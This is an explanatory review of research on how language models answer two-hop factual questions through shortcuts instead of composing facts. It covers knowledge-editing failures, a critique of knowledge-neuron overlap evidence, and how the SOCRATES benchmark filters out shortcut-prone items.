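# Subject-answer shortcuts in multi-hop factual questions

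## What is a two-hop question, and what counts as a shortcut?

A two-hop question requires two facts in sequence. The first identifies something the question does not name, and the second links that thing to the answer. Researchers use these questions to test whether a language model can combine facts it learned separately. But a model can often answer correctly without combining facts, because the name in the question and the answer appeared together so often in its training text that it associates them directly. Researchers call this direct association a shortcut. Shortcuts can make models look better at reasoning than they are. They may also explain why a model sometimes keeps giving an old answer after someone has changed one of the facts behind it.

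Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The model has to complete a sentence by naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. Johansson was born in 1984, and the 1984 Summer Games took place in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson was also born in the United States, so a model that had merely linked her name with that country would give the same answer and be marked correct.

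The parts of the question have short names. Johansson is the subject, e1. The year 1984, which the question never mentions, is the bridge entity, e2. The United States is the final answer, e3. Two relations connect them: r1 takes a person to a birth year, and r2 takes a year to the country that hosted the Summer Olympics. In symbols, r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and putting one inside the other gives the two-hop fact:

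r2(r1(e1)) = e3

The first hop goes from the subject to the bridge entity, and the second goes from the bridge entity to the final answer. The notation treats each relation as a function with a single value, which works for birth years but not for a person's children, so test-makers choose their relations carefully. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used only facts where the answer is either the only one or the best-known one. Their stock example asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The first hop leads to Stevie Wonder, and the second leads to his mother, Lula.

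Composition means reaching the final answer by recalling the first fact and using its result to recall the second. A model can do this through a chain of thought or through latent reasoning. In a chain of thought, it writes the intermediate steps before the answer. For example, it might write that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the 1984 Summer Games were in the United States, then answer "the United States". Once it has written "1984", the second hop is an ordinary one-step question. In latent reasoning, the model writes nothing before the answer, so if it recalls 1984, it does so only inside the network. Researchers testing latent reasoning therefore instruct the model to answer immediately and discard any reply that mentions the bridge entity first. They also ask the two single-hop questions separately (when was Johansson born, and who hosted the 1984 Summer Games), because a model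 that lacks either fact cannot compose the two.

Latent reasoning matters in practice because answers without written steps take less computation to produce. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that reasoning inside the network is also harder for people to monitor.

### Four ways to be right without composing

The Johansson example shows the **subject-answer shortcut**, which is a direct association between subject and final answer that yields the answer without the bridge entity. It is distinctive because it ignores the relation. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, described the same behaviour for one-step facts. They asked whether a model completing "Barack Obama was born in" just picks a place that often appears near Obama's name and ignores the word "born". If so, it should give the same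 place for other relations. The same check works for the Johansson question. If it asked about the Winter Olympics instead of the Summer Olympics, the right answer would be Yugoslavia, since the 1984 Winter Games were in Sarajevo, but a model that relies on the link between Johansson and the United States would still answer "United States".

A **memorised composite fact** is a different case, in which the training text stated the two-hop fact outright and the model stored it as one fact with its own relation. For instance, a magazine profile might remark that Johansson was born in the year the Olympics came to America, and the model might store this under the relation "host country of the Summer Games in the birth year of". This doesn't lead to a wrong answer to the Winter Games question, because the stored fact is only about the Summer Games. It is hard to call this a mistake, since people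 know plenty of composite facts the same way. It still isn't composition, because the model doesn't use the year 1984 to reach the answer.

In the **relation-answer shortcut**, the model guesses from the wording of the question and ignores the subject. For example, "The Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of" suggests "United States" on its own, and the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. To test how strong such guesses can be, *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) blanked out the subject of one-step prompts, so that a model saw only that someone "was born in" some place. For most relations, the spread of answers closely matched the spread with the subject present. The paper describes the model as guessing, with only moderate guidance from the subject. This shows that a correct answer can depend very little on the name in the question. However,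 the match was weak for a minority of relations, and the study used an early type of model that fills in blanks, so the finding does not apply to every question or every current model.

The last route reads the **bridge entity off the subject's name**. Johansson's name contains no hint of 1984, so a different question is needed: what is the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located? "Washington" gives away the country, whether or not the model has ever learned where that university stands. The second hop, from the United States to "The Star-Spangled Banner", may then be perfectly genuine. Only the first hop is a guess. (There is a further wrinkle, which Yang, Kassner and colleagues note: "Washington" probably appears near "The Star-Spangled Banner" in a good deal of text, so part of the subject's name could also lead directly to the answer.)

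Evidence that models guess from names goes back to *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019). The language model BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, who spoke French. When Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answers were too easy to guess from the subject's name, BERT's accuracy on a standard set of facts fell from 29% to 20%. A variant that received a learned code for each entity instead of its name lost only about one point. A guess from a name should not be counted as recall, even though it is often sensible. For example, Elazar and colleagues note that a model that had never read where the physicist Enrico Fermi was born would do well to guess Rome.

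### Why the routes are hard to tell apart

The literature often treats the subject-answer shortcut and the memorised composite fact as the same thing. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a shortcut as a chain of relations that the model treats as one composite relation, which is a memorised composite fact. It then explains the shortcut by how often the subject and the final answer appear together in training text, which is the natural explanation for a subject-answer shortcut. The two are easy to confuse because any sentence that states the composite fact contains both names, so counting texts that contain both names doesn't distinguish them. For one-step facts, Elazar and colleagues did separate memory for a full statement (subject, wording and answer together) from an association between subject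 and answer alone, and both from an association between wording and answer. They estimated that all three affected the predictions of the 32 models they examined, and a model could rely on different ones for different prompts.

A correct answer doesn't show which route produced it. For the Johansson question, every available shortcut leads to "United States", and so does composition. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several pathways at once, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning, with no single procedure determining the answer.

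Evidence from inside the network is also mixed. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) took two-hop tasks that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered correctly and searched its internal states for the intermediate result. When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, they found the English opposite. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even though the model gave the right year. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result appeared. The film case suggests a shortcut but doesn't establish one, because the director may still be represented in a form the method misses.

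### What happens when the first fact changes

The routes give different answers when one of the facts changes and the other stays the same. A knowledge edit is a change to a model meant to replace one stored fact with another. Some methods locate the part of the network where a fact seems to be stored and change the numbers there, while others leave the network unchanged and supply the new fact from an outside memory. Both approaches are meant to update the model without retraining it from scratch.

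Ju and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question of which continent will host the next Olympic Games. A model whose training text put those Games in Japan answers "Asia", and there is no way to tell how it got there. Suppose the host country is then edited from Japan to France. A model that composes will go from the Games to France and from France to Europe. But neither a direct association between "the next Olympic Games" and "Asia" nor a stored composite fact about the host continent runs through Japan, so the edit changes neither. A model using either one still answers "Asia", although it correctly names France when asked for the host country. This is a stale answer, meaning the pre-edit final answer given after an edit that should have changed it.

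The same method works on the Johansson question. Suppose an edit changes her birth year to 1988, when Seoul hosted the Summer Games. The table shows what each route predicts for this edit and for the Winter Games variant above.

| Route | Original question | Winter Games instead of Summer | Summer Games, birth year edited to 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | United States | Yugoslavia | South Korea |
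| Subject-answer shortcut | United States | United States | United States |
| Memorised composite fact | United States | Yugoslavia, if the training text stated that too | United States |
| Relation-answer shortcut | United States | Whatever country the wording suggests | United States |

Guessing from the name works similarly. If we edit the University of Washington's location to Canada, its name still suggests the United States.

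Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues observe that if a model recalls complex facts whole, editing the simple facts underneath them will never be enough to correct the model. A stale answer after such an edit is consistent with a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because a model that composes from a surviving trace of the old first fact would also give a stale answer.

### Where the problem comes from

Researchers worried about shortcuts before they began testing which facts models have stored. In the late 2010s, multi-hop tests usually measured reading comprehension. The system received passages along with the question and had to find the answer in them. HotpotQA, a popular set, had 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote to require information from two Wikipedia articles. In its standard form, the system saw the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. Three papers in 2019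 showed that many of these questions could be answered in only one step.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not connect information across paragraphs. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, when the best systems scored about 70. One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, the bonobo, so a reader can find the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", without looking up the reserve. They also examined 100 questions that link two paragraphs through a bridge entity and judged that only 27 needed more than one hop.

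In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of questions in HotpotQA and 66% in WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset. On WikiHop, a model without access to the passages chose the right option 60% of the time. This resembles the relation-answer shortcut, since the type of answer required already rules out many options.

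*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) uses the phrase "reasoning shortcut" for skipping the first hop. Jiang and Bansal found this pattern in 26 of 50 sampled questions. One asks what a football body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992, and the words "voted" and "1992" are enough to find the sentence with the answer without working out who the father is. When they added decoy documents that matched the keywords equally well, a standard model's share of exactly right answers fell from 42% to 27%. *MuSiQue* (2021), a later test, built its multi-hop questions from single-hop ones and kept combinations in which each step depends on the one before.

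Those systems are long obsolete, and their shortcuts were visible in the passages that came with the question. A model that answers from memory has no passages, and its shortcuts come from training text that outsiders often cannot inspect. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues studied this setting by asking GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single hops right.

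The gap persists in models newer than GPT-3. Using short prompts on four tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tried and 39% for the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Missing knowledge cannot explain the gap, given how it is measured, and the failure can also occur without shortcuts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented symbols with randomly drawn links, which left no real-world associations to exploit. The model learned all the single facts but still failed on two-hop questions whose second fact had never been part of a two-hop example in training.

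The compositionality gap is a generous measure of reasoning because it credits every right answer to composition. Current figures are therefore best read as upper limits on how often models compose facts. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered from memory with written reasoning switched off. They correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions, even though they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the same models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops.

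## Do models store a direct link from subject to final answer?

The shortcut explanation requires that the subject and the final answer appear together in training text, and that the model learn a direct link between them as a result. Ju and colleagues tested both claims in the founding study of this question, then edited the model's facts and erased the neurons they blamed for shortcuts. Their neuron comparison used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 that is now very old.

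### How often the names appear together

The questions came from MQuAKE, a dataset that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published in 2023 to test edited models. Ju and colleagues used 3,000 chains of facts, a thousand each with two, three and four hops. For each chain, they counted the paragraphs containing both the subject and the final answer, first in English Wikipedia and then in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. In Wikipedia, more than two thirds of the pairs appeared together, some over 10,000 times. The table gives a few of their examples.

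| Subject | Final answer | What the question asks for | Wikipedia | Dolma sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | United States of America | Country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO | 35,435 | 205,862 |
| Fanta | Atlanta | Headquarters of the company that makes Fanta | 25,834 | 72,910 |
| Rhode Island | English | Language of the head of government there | 42,754 | 21,279 |
| Jerry Rivers | Donald Trump | Head of state of Rivers's country | 0 | 0 |
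| Nick Rimando | London | Capital of the country where Rimando's sport began | 0 | 0 |

Ju and colleagues argue that a model can link Twitter with the United States without identifying who runs the company. The model has no such link for Jerry Rivers, so it has to identify his country first.

The hypothesis is reasonable, but the counts are cruder than they look. The count of 25,834 Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning both a soft drink and one city is surprisingly high, and the search may have matched words like "fantasy" and "fantastic". "English" near "Rhode Island" will often refer to colonists. It is also unclear whether the counts are of paragraphs or whole articles. The Wikipedia data had about 6.41 million rows, close to the number of articles in the English edition. If Ju and colleagues counted rows, two names could be thousands of words apart and still count as a pair.

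The two-thirds figure also lacks a baseline. Twitter appears in text with many countries, so 35,435 would mean more if we knew the figure for Twitter and, say, Japan. Without that comparison, the count shows only that a model had the opportunity to learn a link, not that the link would favour the right answer over wrong ones.

The counts from the two corpora correlate at 0.74, which Ju and colleagues take as justification for using Wikipedia as a proxy for training text in general. The counts for individual pairs match fairly loosely. Twitter and the United States appear together almost six times as often in the Dolma sample as in Wikipedia, while Rhode Island and English appear together half as often. GPT-J was trained on a third corpus, the Pile, which includes Wikipedia. Ju and colleagues list this mismatch among their study's limitations.

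### How the neuron comparison works

The second half of the test concerns the model's internal workings. Language models of this kind alternate between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's position separately. The units in a feed-forward layer are called neurons, and each has an activation, a number that varies with the input. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that a small set of "knowledge neurons" stores each fact, and devised a way to find them.

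The method scores each neuron by its effect on the correct answer. Take a question and let P be the probability the model gives to that answer. Pick a neuron whose usual activation on this question is w̄. Set the neuron to zero, then raise it back to w̄ in m equal steps, and at each step measure how steeply P responds to a small change in the neuron. The attribution score is the average of these slopes multiplied by w̄:

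Attr(w) = (w̄ / m) × Σ ∂P(k·w̄ / m) / ∂w, summed over k = 1, …, m

The score approximates how much P rises when the neuron goes from off to its usual level. For example, if the model gives the answer a probability of 0.50 with the neuron off and 0.53 with it at its usual level, the score is about 0.03. Ju and colleagues used 20 steps.

Ju and colleagues call a neuron crucial if its score exceeds 0.2. Taken literally, this would mean that a single neuron adds more than 20 percentage points to the probability, which few neurons could do. They probably meant 20% of the highest score for the prompt, which is the cut-off that Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, following the original method.

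They then find the crucial neurons for the multi-hop question and for each of its single-hop questions, and calculate an overlap score:

O = |N_single ∩ N_multi| / |N_single|

Here N_single is the set of crucial neurons for the single-hop questions and N_multi is the set for the multi-hop question. O is therefore the share of single-hop neurons that are also crucial for the multi-hop question. (The paper describes N_single as the intersection of the sets for the separate hops. But it also reports that the single-hop set is about ten times larger than the multi-hop set because it draws on two to four questions, which only makes sense if the sets were pooled.)

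A model that composes should reuse the neurons it needs for the separate facts, so a low overlap score suggests that it reached the answer another way. Ju and colleagues compared rare pairs, which co-occur 10 times or fewer, with frequent pairs, which co-occur more than 10 times. They also compared few-shot prompts, whose examples give only the answers, with chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples include written reasoning. These are the average overlaps, in per cent, at three thresholds.

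| Prompt and type of pair | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, rare | 3.09 | 3.41 | 7.67 |
| Few-shot, frequent | 2.40 | 2.89 | 6.76 |
| Chain of thought, rare | 3.01 | 3.61 | 8.08 |
| Chain of thought, frequent | 2.73 | 3.46 | 7.82 |

At the main threshold of 0.2, the differences are all in the direction the shortcut explanation predicts. Frequent pairs have less overlap than rare ones. Written steps raise the overlap more for frequent pairs (by 0.57 points) than for rare ones (by 0.20), as we'd expect if the steps displace a shortcut that frequent pairs have. The pattern is mostly the same at the other two thresholds, which Ju and colleagues checked on 500 questions each. The exception is rare pairs at 0.1, where written steps slightly lower the overlap.

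### Does low overlap mean a shortcut?

An overlap of 3% can reflect substantial reuse, because the score stays low when one set of neurons is much larger than the other. If the single-hop set is ten times as large as the multi-hop set, the overlap can't exceed about 10%, even when every multi-hop neuron is also a single-hop neuron. With 1,000 single-hop neurons and 100 multi-hop ones, for example, an overlap of 3.4% means that 34 of the 100 multi-hop neurons are shared.

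The overlap score also depends on factors unrelated to how a model reasons. A four-hop chain pools neurons from four questions and a two-hop chain from two, so longer chains have a larger denominator. If frequent pairs came from longer chains, or if their questions had fewer crucial neurons, their overlap would fall without any shortcut. The difference in overlap is half a percentage point, and the averages are reported without margins of error.

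The chain-of-thought results are a useful check on the measure. A shortcut is unnecessary when GPT-J writes out its steps, yet for rare pairs the overlap rises only from 3.41% to 3.61%. The comparison is imperfect, because after writing its steps the model only has to recall the last fact. Still, the score barely distinguishes direct answering from step-by-step reasoning, even though the two procedures are very different.

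Fame may also confound the comparison. Twitter and the United States appear together often partly because each appears often. Models store more information about famous entities and may process questions about them differently even without a direct link. A fair test would compare pairs whose names are equally common but whose co-occurrence counts differ. Splitting the questions at a co-occurrence count of 10 doesn't control for how common the names are.

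For single facts, there is some evidence that how often two names appear together matters beyond how common each name is. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used the OLMo models, whose training text is public. It measured how well a simple linear rule could approximate the model's own step from the subject of a fact to its object, such as from a country to its currency. This score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the object's. But a single fact connects each of these pairs, so the result may not hold for a subject and a final answer that are two facts apart.

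Finally, a model could compose the two facts and still show low neuron overlap. It can't look up the second fact until it has found the bridge entity, so it may do that lookup in later layers, with different neurons than it uses when asked for the fact directly. Tracing the computation layer by layer is a better way to detect this than comparing lists of neurons.

### Doubts about knowledge neurons

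Even if the score were well designed, it would depend on the assumption that knowledge neurons store facts, which several later studies give reasons to doubt.

The most relevant finding is that, for most facts, the knowledge neurons identified change with the wording of the question. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked models for the same fact in several phrasings and checked whether the same neurons turned up each time. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts failed this consistency test under all three methods used to find the neurons. Among the facts that failed, only about 3% of the neurons found with Dai and colleagues' method appeared for more than one phrasing.

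This is very close to the overlap Ju and colleagues found between multi-hop questions and their single-hop questions. The two scores use different formulas and different models, so the match in size is partly coincidence. But a multi-hop question is always worded differently from its single-hop questions. If rewording alone can change most of the neurons, we should expect low overlap whichever route the model takes.

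Niu and colleagues question whether the neurons hold knowledge. They applied the same search to grammar and found that it worked just as well. In BERT, one neuron mattered for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but changed the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2% of cases. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

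Ju and colleagues knew of this criticism and replied that they only needed the neurons to reflect how the model reaches its decisions, not to store facts. That is a fair answer to the objection about storage. If the neurons track words that occur together, they may even be useful for detecting links between names. But they would then be poor evidence that a model *isn't* composing, since that argument requires neurons that reliably mark the use of each single fact.

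*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) raises a further problem with the decision-making interpretation. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, eight of the neurons that the search picked out each appeared for at least 16 of 20 factual prompts, so they can hardly be storing each of those facts. When Balogh switched off the top 20 neurons for each prompt, the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. This was a very small test on one layer of a tiny model, so the result may not apply to GPT-J, but it shows how two questions can share "crucial" neurons that have nothing to do with the facts in either.

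### Evidence from other methods

*Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset called EUREQA to look for the effects of association without using knowledge neurons. It begins with a question about a person who produced the film *Gardener of Eden* and acted in *J. Edgar*. ChatGPT correctly answered Leonardo DiCaprio, but it also almost always answered DiCaprio when given only the two film titles and the word "actor". It could therefore have answered the full question from the names alone, so its correct answer is no evidence that it looked for someone who met both conditions.

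EUREQA removes these helpful names. It replaces *J. Edgar* with "Film A" and describes the film through its connection to another entity, whose name it can also replace. The solver has to start from an entity named at the far end of the chain and work back through up to five layers. Each layer also includes a fact that helps narrow down the answer. In the hard version, that fact fits several entities, so it can't identify the answer by itself. With three layers, ChatGPT changed its answer from DiCaprio to Adam Sandler. Li and colleagues suggest that the association between "Eden" and "Adam" may have caused the change.

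There are 2,991 questions in all. GPT-4 got 76% of the hard one-layer questions and 62% of the hard five-layer questions right with two worked examples in the prompt. Two doctoral students with access to the underlying database averaged 95% on a sample of the five-layer questions. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's errors, since its accuracy stayed at 62% when Li and colleagues added relevant database entries to the prompt.

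The main evidence for shortcuts is a correlation. Li and colleagues used a separate language model to score how similar the answer's name was to the other names in the question, and GPT-4 did better when the similarity was higher. When the similarity was low, the number of layers made little difference. They infer that GPT-4 relied on association instead of following the chain.

This supports the idea that associated names help a model reach the right answer, but it is weak evidence for a direct link from subject to final answer. Similarity scores don't measure how often names appear together in training text. Closely related names may also make a question easier for a model that does follow the chain, because they reduce the plausible options at every step. GPT-4 was also writing out its reasoning, and in 16 of the 20 wrong answers that Li and colleagues examined, it had made up something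 plausible at an intermediate step. In one case it took the founder of a rocket company to be Elon Musk when the chain required Jeff Bezos, so the association led the model to get a hop wrong, not to skip it.

A training experiment gives clearer evidence that models form links between names. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught Llama 3 and Gemma models invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. After training on plain statements of these facts, the models answered every simple question correctly. But they were about as likely to continue "The capital city of Andoria is *not*" with "Copperton" as they were to continue the same sentence without "not" that way. They had learned that the names go together, but largely not how they were related.

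The same models scored only 35% to 39% on two-hop questions, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. Zhang and colleagues then trained new copies on text that conveyed the facts indirectly. For example, a passage might give several cities different colours, then state the colour of Andoria's capital. The new copies scored 81% to 93% on the two-hop questions.

The experiment shows that models as large as 70 billion parameters can learn, from a small amount of text, a link between two names that ignores the surrounding words. But the two names, Andoria and Copperton, belong to a single fact. A subject-answer shortcut would connect Andoria directly to the lion, and Zhang and colleagues did not test for that.

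Khandelwal and Pavlick come closer to answering this question, because they studied two-hop tasks. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers, and they tested whether adding the same list of numbers to the representation of every subject in a task would give roughly the representation of its final answer. The better this worked for a task, the less trace of the bridge entity they found inside the model (r² = 0.65 across tasks for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with similar results for four other models).

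This is good evidence that newer models sometimes have a direct route, though it may not be the kind Ju and colleagues had in mind. When the task is to name the director's birth year, the same adjustment applies to every film, so it works like a general rule. It could succeed because the representation of a film contains information about its period. A link that a model learned from seeing one subject with one answer would be specific to that pair.

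### Is there a replication on newer models?

No one appears to have published a replication of Ju and colleagues' experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is Wang, Chen and colleagues' *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), which uses a different measure. They wrote 4,550 two-hop questions about popular entities and tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found the knowledge neurons for each single fact, then checked whether those neurons were about as active during the two-hop question as when they asked for the fact directly. If the neurons for either fact were much less active, they classed a correct answer as a shortcut.

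By this standard, 44% of Mistral's correct immediate answers were shortcuts, along with 39% of Llama 2's and 28% of Llama 3's. When the prompt included examples of written reasoning, the shares fell to between 2% and 11%. Ju and colleagues also found fewer shortcuts with written steps, but the difference they found was much smaller.

The details fit less well with a direct link. In most of the supposed shortcuts, the neurons for the second fact were active and those for the first were not. That looks more like a model guessing the bridge entity, or guessing from the wording of the question. A link that bypassed both facts should leave both sets inactive, which Wang and colleagues rarely saw. They also did not count subject-answer co-occurrences, so their results can't show whether frequent pairs produce more shortcuts.

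In another test on Llama 3, switching off the knowledge neurons for the first fact made 38% of correct two-hop answers wrong, compared with 4% for random neurons. The model seems to have needed the first fact for at least those questions. The difference was smaller in Llama 2, at 38% against 26%. The doubts about what knowledge neurons do apply to all these figures.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports, for two datasets, that when models answer two-hop questions correctly, their internal states show a direct dependency between the subject and the final answer. However, composing the two hops successfully also makes the answer depend on the subject, so the finding is compatible with either a stored direct link or composition.

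A model can also have a direct link without relying on it. *CaKE* (2025) selected questions that seemed to involve shortcuts, because Llama 3 8B could answer them correctly even when the prompt left out the first relation. For example, a model might name Paris from "capital" and "Eiffel Tower", with no mention of the country where the tower stands. After an edit to the first fact, the model gave the correctly updated answer to about 65% of the full two-hop questions, which a fixed link to the old answer could not have produced.

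## How is a test built that shortcuts cannot pass?

A model can learn a direct link between a subject and an answer only from text that contains both. Test-makers can therefore search training text and drop any question whose subject and answer appear together. This may leave few questions in an existing test. Yang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the Johansson example, checked Compositional Celebrities, the questions that Press and colleagues wrote to measure the compositionality gap. For 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%), at least one document in Dolma v1.5 contains both the subject and the final answer.

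Press and colleagues tried to avoid questions that a model could have seen before. They combined facts that are individually common but rarely put together, asking, for example, who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. This is a reasonable defence against memorised composite facts, since hardly anyone has written the combined fact down, but it does much less against subject-answer shortcuts. A page about 1994 could easily list both Bieber's birth and José María Olazábal's win at the Masters.

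The share of questions whose subject and answer appear together in Dolma ranges from 20.5% to 100%, depending on the type of question. Deleting these questions would therefore remove some types entirely and leave a test made up mostly of a few others.

If a question's subject and answer appear in the same document, a model had the chance to learn a link between them but may not have learned it. Ju and colleagues' counts have the same limitation. Shared documents are also less informative for celebrities, who appear in documents with almost everything. Still, when a question's subject and answer share a document, a right answer is only weak evidence that the model combined the separate facts.

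### Building SOCRATES

Yang and colleagues built a test called SOCRATES ("ShOrtCut-fRee lATent rEaSoning"), which they posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They started with about 100,000 candidate cases and removed the ones that a model might get right without combining facts.

They first chose which relations to combine, because some combinations allow shortcuts for almost any subject. The capital of someone's birth country is a poor choice, for instance, because many people study or work in that capital and their biographies mention it. The country's national anthem is a better choice because few biographies mention an anthem.

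A combination can be safe for most subjects but unsafe for others, so the researchers added exclusions for particular relations. For example, the Johansson question asks which country hosted the Summer Games in a person's birth year. That may be fine for a chemist, but it is riskier for an Olympic rower, whose biography may discuss several host countries.

Then they removed names that reveal the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does. A search for shared documents may miss these cases because the hint is in the question itself.

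In the next and largest check, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents for the known aliases of each subject and final answer. They deleted a case if any alias of the subject appeared in the same document as any alias of the answer. The Johansson question would fail this check. They also used Google Search to look for pages containing both names, because the open collections don't include everything on the web. They ended up with 7,232 cases, about 7% of the original number.

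Any cut-off higher than one shared document would be hard to defend, because the number of exposures a model needs probably depends on its size. Deleting a case over one document may seem strict, since Ju and colleagues counted a pair as rare if it appeared together up to 10 times. For single facts, however, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* found that two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters formed near-perfect linear links after far fewer joint appearances than a 1-billion-parameter model needed. The comparison covers only three models, but it suggests that a cut-off suited to a small model could be too lenient for a large one.

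### How reliable is the document search?

The search tool is called WIMBD, after the paper that introduced it, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). It can count the documents in a large corpus that contain a given phrase or a given pair of phrases. It matches strings of characters rather than the things they refer to, so it makes two kinds of error.

The first is a false match. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) measured how often this happens on English Wikipedia. It labelled the people, places and things mentioned in every article, including indirect mentions, and compared searches using these labels with ordinary string searches. When a string search ignored capital letters and included aliases, the share of its results that were about the right entity fell as low as 27%. For the labelled search, that share stayed above 97%. For example, the listed aliases for Buffalo, New York,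 include "City of Light", which is much better known as a name for Paris.

False matches are mostly harmless in a test like SOCRATES because they remove good questions without letting bad ones in. But an entity with a short or common alias will match many unrelated documents, so the remaining questions probably lean towards entities with distinctive names.

The second error, a missed match, does let bad questions in. A passage about the Buffalo Bills may call them only "the team", and a string search for the full name will miss it. Searching whole documents reduces the problem, since most articles give the full name somewhere. Indirect mentions may also have less effect on what the model learns. Gottesman and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on their labelled text, and among facts that came up often, the ones the model learned were more likely to have had both names spelled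 out.

However, whole documents are a very broad unit. The longest document in the Pile has about 28 million tokens (words or parts of words). Two names at opposite ends of it would count as appearing together, even though a model processes text in pieces far too short to contain both. Using whole documents therefore also errs on the side of deleting too much.

### Scoring a model

Removing shared documents deals with the subject-answer shortcut and mostly deals with memorised composite facts, but a model can still guess an answer from the wording. Guesses differ between models, so Yang and colleagues check for them each time they test a model.

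Ablated prompts, which are versions of a question with part of it missing, are used to find questions that a model can guess. For the Johansson question, the ablated prompt could leave out her name and ask only for the host of the Summer Games in someone's birth year. If the model still answers "United States", the full question is guessable for that model and doesn't count.

Like other tests of latent reasoning, they also discard replies that state the bridge entity before the answer, whether or not the answer is right.

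The score is called latent composability:

latent composability = R / K

K is the number of usable, non-guessable questions for which the model has learned both facts, and R is the number of those it answers correctly without written steps.

Suppose a model knows both facts for 700 two-hop questions and answers 140 of them correctly. Of those 140 answers, 60 are guessable, and in another 10 the model named the bridge entity first.

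| Invented example | Questions counted | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| After removing 60 guessable cases | 640 | 80 | 12.5% |
| After also removing 10 unusable cases | 630 | 70 | 11% |

The filters remove only a tenth of the questions but nearly halve the score, because every question they remove had been marked right. The older method would give this model a compositionality gap of 80%, which implies that it composes facts 20% of the time, compared with 11% after filtering.

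### How much do the safeguards matter?

Yang and colleagues measured how much shortcuts inflate real models' scores by comparing SOCRATES with a matched test that lacked these safeguards. Scores were about three times higher on the matched test.

This comparison is probably the best single piece of evidence that ordinary two-hop tests overstate composition. The same models answered both sets of questions, so differences between models can't explain the result. If a test-maker skips the safeguards and finds that a model composes 30% of the time, they should suspect that the real figure is closer to 10%.

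Shortcuts may not account for the whole factor of three, though. Fame may be a confounder, as it was in Ju and colleagues' neuron comparison. Models recall famous facts more easily, so even a model that does compose might do better on the unprotected test.

### What the filters cost

The most obvious weakness is that nobody outside the company that made a commercial model can search its training text. The 4.8 billion documents are a large sample of public text, but they leave out private and licensed material and anything written after the collections were made. Even for older models, the searchable text often differs from the training text. *What's In My Big Data?* marks GPT-2, BLOOM and LLaMA as having used different versions of the corpora its tool can search. Google Search covers newer pages, but it can't show whether a particular model was trained on them.

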